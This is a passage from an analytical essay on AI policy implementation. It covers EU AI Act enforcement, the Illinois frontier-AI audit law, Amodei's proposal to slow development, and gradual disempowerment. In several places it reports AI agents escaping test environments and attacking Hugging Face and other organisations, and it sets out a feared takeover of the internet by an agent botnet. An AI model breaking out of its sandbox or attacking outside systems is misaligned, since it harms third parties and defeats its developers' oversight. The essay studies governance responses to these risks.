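### From a request for information to a consequence

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

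The office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The duty to publish had applied for a year by then, though without any threat of a fine. The share of developers that failed to publish is unknown, because it is unclear how many have this duty.

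OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations, also during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had taken place and which had occurred in Europe.

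In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. About five months after the first disclosures, the Commission had sent a request, received an answer and sent a second request. A formal investigation, a finding and a penalty would still have to follow.

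The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its scope, and it exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure of the risk assessment that developers must carry out for their models. That sounds plausible, since a developer whose test agents attack outside companies has evidently misjudged a risk. But developers have good lawyers and a lot to lose, and a dispute over scope could delay enforcement by years.

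Another weakness is that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to European leaders summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories, who include three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The evaluation unit has 36 people, so the EU probably cannot check many of these claims yet.

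### What the companies promised

Voluntary pledges have a much shorter chain, since the company that makes the promise must also keep it. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight commitments on matters such as security testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

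Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

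The difference between "not verified" and "not done" is especially important here, because a company may guard its weights well but say little about how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The zeros show that outsiders cannot check the promise, but not how many companies broke it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most capable models, and a few others joined later. Twelve companies, at most three quarters of the signatories, had done so by the end of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would have reached 52 percent. The low scores partly reflect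 a demanding standard. They can't be compared with the White House scores, which measured companies' disclosed conduct rather than the quality of their plans.

A company can also change its pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause developing more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

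Anthropic argued, in effect, that competition had made its promise pointless to keep. The argument is reasonable, and it describes a structural risk from the position of a company exposed to it. But every competitor could make the same argument at the same time, and the original pledge was valuable because it seemed to rule that argument out. A pledge that needs only one company's consent can be obtained quickly, but that company can also withdraw it on its own.

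### Twenty middle powers

Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models, and can only regulate models built elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) call such places AI middle powers in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and legislative proposals of nineteen such countries and the EU, up to 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision separately. They looked for four kinds of provision that together form a chain from foreseeing a harm to reporting it: duties to assess severe risks, ways to evaluate models, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents.

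Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one in every area. Binding law contained 22 percent of the provisions. Outside the EU, no binding rule required developers to have their models evaluated.

Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample lack the power to act on what they find. A government institute might establish that a model helps people to build weapons, but then could only publish a report or contact a ministry. In the multiplicative model, these countries have built the early links of the chain, but the next link's chance of success is close to zero, so better evaluations would barely raise the chance that a dangerous model is withdrawn or changed. Prohibitions have a similar gap. They cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually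 has to wait until somebody has misused it.

An evaluation body without powers may still be useful. It can train experts whom a later law would need, and developers may cooperate more freely with an institute that cannot fine them. The mapping, a working paper, covers which duties the texts contain and how binding they are, but not whether anyone has carried them out. The commentator Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues set out to test, would not expect much from stronger provisions. He thinks that these countries cannot constrain developers abroad and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. The small share of binding provisions fits his view, but it could equally mean that the countries have not tried to constrain those developers.

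### Using these rates for future links

If a new chain includes the link "a large American agency publishes a required plan", the 2024 results suggest a chance of about 0.6 that this happens by the deadline and 0.85 that it happens within a month of it, as long as a central office supplies a template and keeps a public list. Without that support, the 2022 inventories suggest a chance below 0.5. Agency size also matters, since all 24 main departments and agencies published their 2024 plans within weeks of the deadline, while only 6 of the 11 other large agencies published a plan or statement.

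Multiplying such figures along a chain is risky because failures can share causes. The same late memo, unclear list of agencies and change of president contributed to all 36 missing AI plans, so the plans are closer to one observation of a badly run mandate than to 36 observations of separate agencies.

Like the development banks' ratings, these rates leave out efforts that failed before they started, such as bills that died in committee or pledges that companies declined to sign. They therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of the first steps in a chain that still needs a legislature to act. Most of the rates are also based on counts of documents, so they are a poor guide to steps that require someone to give up money or control. The postponed duties for high-risk systems require this, as did the American duty to offer people an opt-out.

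No case under the AI Act has yet completed the final links of the chain, from a regulator's finding to a change in what a developer does. The nearest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces against large technology companies. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that act, of €120 million, in December 2025. At that pace, proceedings against an AI developer that began in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028, though one case can't establish a success rate.

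## The chains of action proposed against structural AI risk

Most remedies for structural AI risk consist of steps that nobody has yet taken, so the completion rates of past AI policies are only a rough guide to them. Three proposals show how much the chains differ. In the first, governments would measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state, and respond when it falls. The second is already law in Illinois and will require the largest AI developers to pay for a yearly outside audit. In the third, developers and eventually governments would agree to slow AI development.

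### Measuring human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sorts its remedies into four groups: measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI systems, strengthening people's influence, and finding out how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. Much of this depends on measurement, because a government that cannot detect the loss of influence has no reason to act on it.

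Some of the measures extend existing statistics. Economists already track labour's share of national income, and Kulveit and colleagues would add AI's share, as a category separate from labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. For the state, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and use the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand their laws.

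The proposal does not assign this work to anyone. With plausible actors filled in, the chain looks like this:

| Actor | Required act | Depends on | Required or optional | Evidence that the actor can and will act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Define human influence so that others can measure it | Nothing earlier | Required | Still an open research question |
| Statistical offices and agencies | Collect the figures every year | A definition, and companies that answer | Required, though universities could collect some | Labour's share is a routine statistic, but American agencies' lists of their AI uses are patchy |
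| Researchers and advisers | Name a danger level | Several years of figures | Required | Also an open question |
| Legislatures | Pass a remedy | An agreed danger level and a majority | Any of several remedies would be a start | They have passed AI safety laws, which cost companies less |
| Regulators and tax offices | Enforce it | A law, staff and money | Required | Mixed record on AI so far |
| Other governments | Do much the same | Their own legislatures | Required where work can move abroad | Little so far |
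| Companies and officials | Leave real decisions to people | Enforcement at home and abroad | Required | Competition pushes the other way |

Defining human influence may be the hardest link, even though it needs nobody's permission. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis in 98 cases out of 100 may be checking each one and finding the system good, or she may have stopped checking. A count of her decisions would look the same either way. Kulveit and colleagues list as unsolved problems how to distinguish helping people from displacing them, and the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical.

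Without a threshold, nobody has to act on the figures. A legislature could watch labour's share fall for ten years and still argue about whether it had fallen far enough. The share may also change slowly. By the paper's figures, it has stayed near 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and an economy can look healthy by the usual measures while people lose influence over it.

The legislature could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue and spend the money on people. Having several options improves the odds, but all of them could fail for the same reason. They each give up some of the value of AI, so companies gain by evading these measures and countries gain by declining to join. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps".

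They also wrote in January 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Since then, lawmakers have mainly addressed other dangers. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois concern catastrophic risks from the most capable models, not a slow loss of influence. The nearest thing to an official measure is probably the American agencies' inventories of AI systems, which don't show how much the officials who use the systems still decide.

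### Auditing developers in Illinois

The Illinois chain is much further along. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

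According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the audit duty applies to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models if they earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

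DLA Piper (2026) explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then comply with it. The auditor will therefore largely check whether a company followed its own framework. The audit is still a real change, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws, which rely on what developers disclose.

By the rules for counting links set out earlier, the chain has eight:

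| Actor | Required act | Depends on | Required or optional | Evidence that the actor can and will act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois legislature and Congress | Leave the law in force | Nothing earlier | Required | An attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws |
| Auditors | Hire people able to judge a frontier developer | Demand created by the law | Required | A few evaluators already do similar work |
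| State officials or auditors | Settle what an audit must check | Developers' frameworks | Required, but either could do it | Each developer writes its own framework |
| Developers | Open their records and systems | An agreed scope | Required | Anthropic has let evaluators in, with limits |
| Auditors | Find serious faults and report them | Access and independence | Whistleblowers or incident reports could also reveal a fault | Developers hire their own auditors |
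| Attorney General | Act on the findings | A clear report | Required for a penalty | No audits before 2028 |
| Developers | Correct the fault | A penalty, or bad publicity | Required | Unknown |
| The industry as a whole | Compete in a less dangerous way | Changed conduct at several companies | Required for a structural effect | Unknown |

Congress could still override the law before the first audit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the 2025 attempt to block state regulation of AI without putting a federal law in place. Amodei wants any new federal law to leave states free to go further. A federal law that removed this freedom could also end the California and New York rules, so having three state laws gives less security than it seems.

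The best evidence about access comes from a voluntary arrangement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The Illinois bill has rules on access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), but a company that wants to withhold something from an auditor can still dispute what those rules cover.

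An auditor known for harsh findings may also struggle to find clients. Anthropic has itself proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Even an honest auditor with full access can only be as demanding as the framework allows. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's compliance framework for California's law is separate from its own scaling policy, and he worries that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use.

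Nobody has measured the chances at any of these links. If each has the same chance, given that the earlier ones held, the results are:

| Assumed chance at each link | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |

The link chances are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the result. With equal chances, no link matters more than another, but the links differ in how far their chances could plausibly be from 0.90. The ranges below are also assumptions. Each row varies one link and keeps the other seven at 0.90.

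| Link | Assumed range | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| The law stays in force | 0.60–0.95 | 0.29–0.45 |
| Qualified auditors exist | 0.80–0.98 | 0.38–0.47 |
| Someone settles what to check | 0.60–0.95 | 0.29–0.45 |
| Developers give enough access | 0.70–0.95 | 0.33–0.45 |
| Auditors report serious faults | 0.50–0.90 | 0.24–0.43 |
| The Attorney General acts | 0.50–0.90 | 0.24–0.43 |
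| Developers correct the fault | 0.50–0.95 | 0.24–0.45 |
| The industry competes less dangerously | 0.05–0.50 | 0.02–0.24 |

The step from corrected faults to a changed industry matters most. Even with the most favourable value for that step, the whole chain has only a 0.24 chance of success. If the goal were only for a developer to correct a fault, the chain would have seven links and, at 0.90 each, a 0.48 chance of success.

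The calculation is probably too pessimistic for that more modest goal. A developer that expects an audit may fix a fault beforehand, so nobody has to find or penalise it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that employees get confidential channels for raising concerns. Audits also recur. If each annual audit had an independent, even chance of catching a fault, the probability of catching it within three years would be 0.875, though an auditor who misses a fault once may well miss it again for the same reason.

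The fine alone is unlikely to deter developers much. The maximum of $3 million is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the audit duty begins, and a smaller percentage for companies with more revenue. The European AI Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to 3 percent of revenue. An embarrassing published finding may worry a developer more, because customers and investors can read it.

### Slowing down by agreement

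The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Amodei (2026) linked to it that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he proposed his own plan. He had become convinced that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

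Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, because the other two require other parties to act. He also wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so they don't form a strict chain.

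| Actor | Required act | Depends on | Required or optional | Evidence that the actor can and will act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Let evaluators work inside | Each company's own consent | Required to verify a limit | Anthropic has begun and OpenAI has promised to |
| Evaluators | Report what they see | Access and the right to publish | Required | METR can publish, but Anthropic can redact some details |
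| Developers in democracies | Agree on a limit | Legal permission and trust | Optional if a law sets the limit | General support, but no agreed limit |
| American government | Permit an agreement or impose a limit | A majority, or a willing administration | Probably required | Amodei published an outline for a law in November |
| United States and China | Accept comparable limits | A way to check compliance | Required for a global slowdown | A hotline for reporting incidents |
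| Developers | Slow down and use the time for safety | A limit they believe others will keep | Required | Commercial pressure works against it |

The proposal for embedded evaluators has made real progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. But METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Mowshowitz thinks the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because real employee-like access would expose intellectual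 property.

Success here is weak evidence about the chance of agreeing on a limit. An evaluator may embarrass a company or expose some of its secrets, but the company can keep training at full speed. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he also thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would not address Amodei's main worry, because AI systems that help build their successors do so inside the company. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the full plan. It also notes that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible stock market listing and that xAI has raised $20 billion, so both have investors to satisfy.

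If six companies had to agree, and each independently had a 0.90 chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would be 0.53. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent. A company loses much less by slowing down if its rivals do the same, so a few early agreements might bring in the others, and a refusal by one large company might end the attempt. Amodei thinks good practices already spread this way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in them. Practices that help a company hire could plausibly spread through hiring, but training more slowly than a rival could make it harder to attract ambitious researchers.

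The government also has to take part, because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without its support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives what Amodei calls an early outline of a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The botnet he feared in September could arrive between March and September 2027, so Congress would have to move very quickly to pass a law and put it into effect by then. The Illinois audits will come too late. Of the steps described so far, only the voluntary ones are likely to be in place in time. That may be why Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, urges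 companies to set standards while the law is still on its way.

Coordination with China is the least developed part. The hotline lets the two governments tell each other about incidents, but it doesn't require either to slow down. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. These restrictions may help a domestic limit win support in Washington, but they may also make China less willing to agree to a joint one.

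### Actors a proposal leaves out

A proposal can have good odds at every link and still fail because it omits someone whose cooperation it needs. Le, Bui and colleagues tried to check for such omissions systematically with an earlier system, which they document in an appendix to *GPS-BENCH* (September 2026). The check isn't part of the scored benchmark, which tests how well language models forecast whether an AI policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them.

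In that earlier system, a measure is complete only if it covers the actors needed for implementation, verification and enforcement. It sorts actors into ten groups by what they control, including developers, suppliers of computing power, regulators, evaluators, foreign states and the businesses that deploy AI. It then calculates how well a measure closes off a particular way of failing:

C = r × a × v × e × t × h

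Here *r* is the measure's relevance to that failure, *a* its coverage of actors, *v* verification, *e* enforcement, *t* timeliness, and *h* containment, meaning whether anyone can still recall the technology once it has spread. If a necessary factor is close to zero, the failure remains possible however good the others are. Le and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability. They use it to find the factor whose repair would help most. In seven test scenarios, they found the same factor when they replaced the product with the lowest factor value or with a kind of sum.

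They distinguish seven failure mechanisms. The examples in the last column apply them to the three proposals:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | Work goes on in a country outside the rule | China does not join a slowdown |
| Enforcement gap | A duty carries no real penalty | A large developer can easily afford Illinois's fine |
| Capability leakage | Theft or an insider takes a capability out of its holder's control | Somebody steals a model that its developer is holding back |
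| Open-weight proliferation | People copy a published model, and nobody can recall it | Local copies escape limits on what AI may decide |
| Governance lag | The rule arrives after the harm | A dangerous swarm appears before the first Illinois audit |
| Rivalry acceleration | Competitors speed up for fear of each other | One developer refuses to slow down and the others follow |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one supplier, so its failure spreads | Statistics count AI decisions but not how many come from one model |

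The check shows a large gap in the Illinois law, which covers developers, auditors and a regulator, but not the businesses and agencies that use AI. Those users are the ones who replace people in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The method's results are uneven. Given neutral summaries of 57 cases, a language model found 117 of the 125 actor groups involved but also named 80 that were not. Le and colleagues call this the safe direction of error. It is safe for drawing up a list of people to consult but less safe for finding gaps, because a system that counts nearly everybody as involved will find something missing from every proposal. The causal chains were also fragile. When a model tried to refute every step, none of the 57 survived, though 27 did after the researchers spelled out the evidence for each step.

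The system is better at identifying the kind of failure than the link that broke. A language model that had not seen the answers chose the same cause as the official inquiry for 8 of 11 past failures. In 26 reports from a database of AI incidents, the expected mechanism was among the system's top two choices 20 times, but it identified the expected weak link only about 5 times. Some of these misses may be errors in the expected answers, which came from fixed rules rather than inquiries. When "other" was allowed as an answer, only 7 of the 26 incidents fitted any of the seven mechanisms, because most involved faulty products. A warning from this system that a law has an enforcement gap is therefore worth investigating, but its choice of which link to repair is weak evidence.

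The scored benchmark is much larger, covering 1,233 policy documents. From the text alone, a model predicted whether a proposal would pass with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 (the average of its accuracy on proposals that passed and on those that failed). Adding information about events before the proposal raised this to 0.89, but knowing only where the proposal came from gave 0.86, so the rest of the information added little. Simulated negotiation was worse than a single model at predicting who would gain or lose. A single model that saw all the actors at once scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate models that each played one actor scored 0.65, rising to 0.70 after three rounds of exchanging messages.

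In one of the simulations, thirteen simulated actors, including governments and companies, discussed American chip export controls. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the instructions required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction, so the result isn't evidence of how willing either government is to cooperate. They also acknowledge that their sources are mostly in English, with many from the United States, and that public records miss private negotiations. Even the oldest model they tested could recall some outcomes from after its supposed training cutoff, which makes its forecasts look better than they would be for new laws.

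### From an obeyed rule to a changed structure

A useful test of the final step is to imagine that everyone obeys the rule and ask whether an actor who holds back still loses to one who does not. If so, the rule has not changed the structure.

The Illinois audit would not catch gradual disempowerment. A company can replace its staff with a model that is secure, honest and carefully tested. Kulveit and colleagues stress that societies can drift away from human interests even when every AI system does exactly what its operator asked. For this risk, the law would be a design failure even with perfect compliance, so the assumed range for the last link starts as low as 0.05.

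The law could do more about the race between developers. If all large developers must pay for an audit, none gains an advantage by skipping it. But each is audited against its own framework, and a company that promises little is easier to certify than one that promises a lot, so the law may reward vague frameworks. Publishing the frameworks counters this by letting outsiders compare them, but only if customers or regulators care about the differences.

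A binding agreement to slow down would act on the structure more directly, by removing some of the advantage of moving fast for as long as its members kept to it. It would not stop businesses from replacing people with the models they already have. Amodei thinks that if developers used the delay for safety research, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But a developer could obey the limit and spend the time on products instead. Evaluators would then have to judge how well it was using the time, which is much harder than checking that it had not trained a larger model.

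Some remedies might make the problem worse. Suppose a government taxes AI revenue heavily and pays every citizen an income. This would make people richer, but the government would depend on AI companies for money and citizens would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the remedy protects people's income by giving the state more power over them. The government could meet every target for collection and payment and still have less reason to listen to its citizens.

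### Whether the institutions are weakening

Each of these chains relies on legislatures, regulators or courts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions will become less willing to act for the general public as they need the public less and as AI companies gain more money for lobbying. They compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens they do not need to tax. If they are right, the same unwillingness would lower the chance of success at nearly every link of all three chains.

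There is little sign that it explains today's delays. By the paper's figures, American labour still receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the state still depends on its people much as before. Late standards and missing agency plans have more ordinary explanations, and Oakland had the same kinds of delay in the 1960s. Companies already have reasons to oppose some AI rules, but industries lobbied governments long before AI.

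The American states are a small test of whether dependence on AI companies weakens a government's will to regulate them. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, legislated before New York and Illinois, which is evidence against the idea. But Illinois, which has much less of the industry, passed the more demanding law. Three states are too few to settle the matter, and none of them depends on AI revenue as much as the argument requires.

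Oil states are a stronger but imperfect comparison. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so the state still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which the state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, and no country provides a precedent for that.

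Their scenario also needs AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity*, a critique from August 2026, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption shared by several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including theirs and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Progress could stall, or an accident could provoke a strong political response. The attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown. In the earlier version of GPS-Bench, a language model estimated that a frontier AI licensing bill that had failed in reality would have had a 0.82 chance of adoption if it had come a week after a catastrophic AI attack. This is only a model's guess, but it fits the common observation that disasters make laws easier to pass. However, a slow loss of influence might never produce such a disaster.

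The argument is best treated as a forecast, and the longer a chain takes, the more the predicted weakening would reduce its chance of success. For example, a chain might have eight links, each with a 0.95 chance of success today that falls by three percentage points a year. If the sponsor attempts four links this year and four next year, the whole chain has a 0.58 chance, not far below the 0.66 it would have without weakening. At one link a year, the last link's chance falls to 0.74 and the whole chain's to 0.25. Of the three proposals, measuring human influence would probably suffer most, because researchers need several years of figures before they can say what level is dangerous.

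## Shortening the chain

If the odds at each link get worse over time, a shorter chain means both fewer chances of a refusal and less time for the odds to fall. Sponsors usually have some choice over the number of links, since many clearances exist only because of how somebody designed the policy.

### Starting from the conduct that must change

Planners tend to work from the top down. A legislature sets a goal, a ministry writes rules and an agency hires inspectors, all to change how somebody at the bottom behaves. The political scientist Richard Elmore called this forward mapping, and he thought it encouraged the belief that people at the top control everything below them. *Backward mapping* (Elmore, 1979) proposes the reverse. A planner who maps backward first names the conduct that creates the need for a policy, then finds the actor closest to it. The planner asks whether that actor can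 change the conduct and what the actor would need to do so. A higher level enters the plan only if it can supply something the lower one lacks.

Applied to the Illinois audit chain, the method might go like this:

1. Name the conduct. "Unsafe development" is too vague. A usable version is that engineers start a test of AI agents without confirming that the agents cannot reach outside computers. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did attack outside organisations during tests.
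2. Find the nearest actor able to change it. The engineers could, but they are working to a deadline. The head of the testing team can require a second person to check the isolation before each run.
3. Ask what that actor lacks. The head of testing probably knows how to do the check but may have no authority to hold up a run that the company wants finished. The company's executives can grant it.
4. Ask whether the executives have a reason to grant it. If they fear another public break-in, the plan can stop inside the company. If they don't, a large customer could demand the check in a contract, or the state could apply pressure.
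5. Ask for no more from the state than this requires. A duty to report break-outs and protection for employees who report skipped checks might be enough, and the Illinois law contains versions of both. An annual audit could later confirm that the checks took place, but the first correction would not have to wait for it.

The forward chain, from the law to a corrected fault, had seven links and a 0.48 chance of success if each link had a 0.90 chance of holding. The version that stays inside the company has three links: the executives must grant the authority, the head of testing must use it, and the engineers must comply. At the same odds per link, its chance of success is 0.73. If the executives act only because of the law, then the law's survival and the state's willingness to enforce it are links again, and the chance falls to 0.59.

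Backward mapping is harder to apply to structural risks. Suppose companies hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals do. A company's managers can stop, but they need to know that their rivals will stop too, and nobody inside the company can assure them of that. The plan then needs a legislature, and an international agreement if the rivals are abroad. Backward mapping is still useful because it shows that the legislature has to provide a rule that binds competitors equally.

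Sometimes the nearest actor who can fix a problem is lower down than expected. An official who approves 300 AI recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each. The manager who sets the workload could change that but lacks the staff. A limit of 20 an hour would allow three minutes per case, and a budget office could pay for the extra staff without any new law on AI.

An obvious weakness of Elmore's method is that the actor nearest the problem may profit from it. World Airways was closest to hiring decisions in Oakland, and it wanted few constraints on them. The method can also lead planners to focus on conduct that is easy to change rather than on what voters asked for. Elmore later recommended mapping in both directions and comparing the results.

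### Putting several agreements into one

*Packaging* means settling several clearances in one negotiation. Bowen calculated that if Oakland's 70 clearances were grouped into ten packages, each with a 0.95 chance of agreement, the chance of obtaining all of them would be 0.60, compared with 0.028 for 70 separate requests. Ten was a hypothetical number, but Oakland's decision points involved only 18 different combinations of actors. EDA could in principle have met each combination once and settled all its business with them, which would give a 0.40 chance of obtaining every clearance if each of the 18 packages had a 0.95 chance of agreement.

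These results assume that a package of several items is as easy to agree on as a single item. If a package is only as likely to succeed as all its items would be separately, packaging gains nothing. Seven independent items at 0.95 each have a joint chance of 0.70, and ten such packages have a joint chance of 0.028, the same as 70 separate items. Any chance above 0.70 per package is an improvement. At 0.80, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.11, about four times the chance with separate items, and at 0.90 it is 0.35.

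An agency may accept a request it would otherwise refuse if the request is packaged with others that it values enough. Say an agency values three requests at +5, +4 and −6. Asked separately, it grants the first two and refuses the third. Asked for all three at once, it comes out ahead by 3 and may well agree. If it values them at +2, +1 and −6, it refuses the package, and the sponsor loses the two requests that the agency would have granted separately. Packaging is therefore useful with actors who want something else from the sponsor. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare might have accepted the Oakland training plan if EDA had offered to help pay for the centre the plan threatened.

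Fewer negotiations can also take less time. Done one after another, 70 requests of three weeks each take 210 weeks, while 18 negotiations of eight weeks each take 144. The shorter schedule leaves less time for parties to withdraw from early agreements. If each agreement has a 2 percent annual risk of withdrawal, the chance that all still stand when the last is reached is 6 percent for the 70 and 62 percent for the 18.

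A package may remove fewer clearances than it seems to, because it often settles only the outline. Edward Quade's working paper *Implementation* (1980) gives the example of a city that decides to build a subway. The study behind the decision compared subways with buses and streetcars, but didn't need to settle which street corner the station near city hall would occupy. When someone has to make detailed choices like this, merchants on the losing corner protest, suburbs object to parking lots, and bus passengers fight for their old routes. Each dispute adds a clearance that the agreement to build a subway seemed to include.

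Large packages are also exposed to the "piling on" that Bardach described. In a passage that Quade reproduces, Bardach compares a programme with early successes to a cash-rich company that attracts takeover bids, and warns that the programme's original supporters may leave. The sponsor can limit piling on by fixing the list of items before outsiders know that the package is likely to pass.

### Rules that need no further decision

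A legislature can sometimes make later decisions in advance. It can set a date for a duty to begin, a default that applies unless changed, or a trigger that brings a measure into force when a figure passes a set threshold. American pensioners used to get increases for inflation only when Congress voted for them. Since 1975 pensions have followed a price index automatically, so Congress no longer has to vote on an increase each year.

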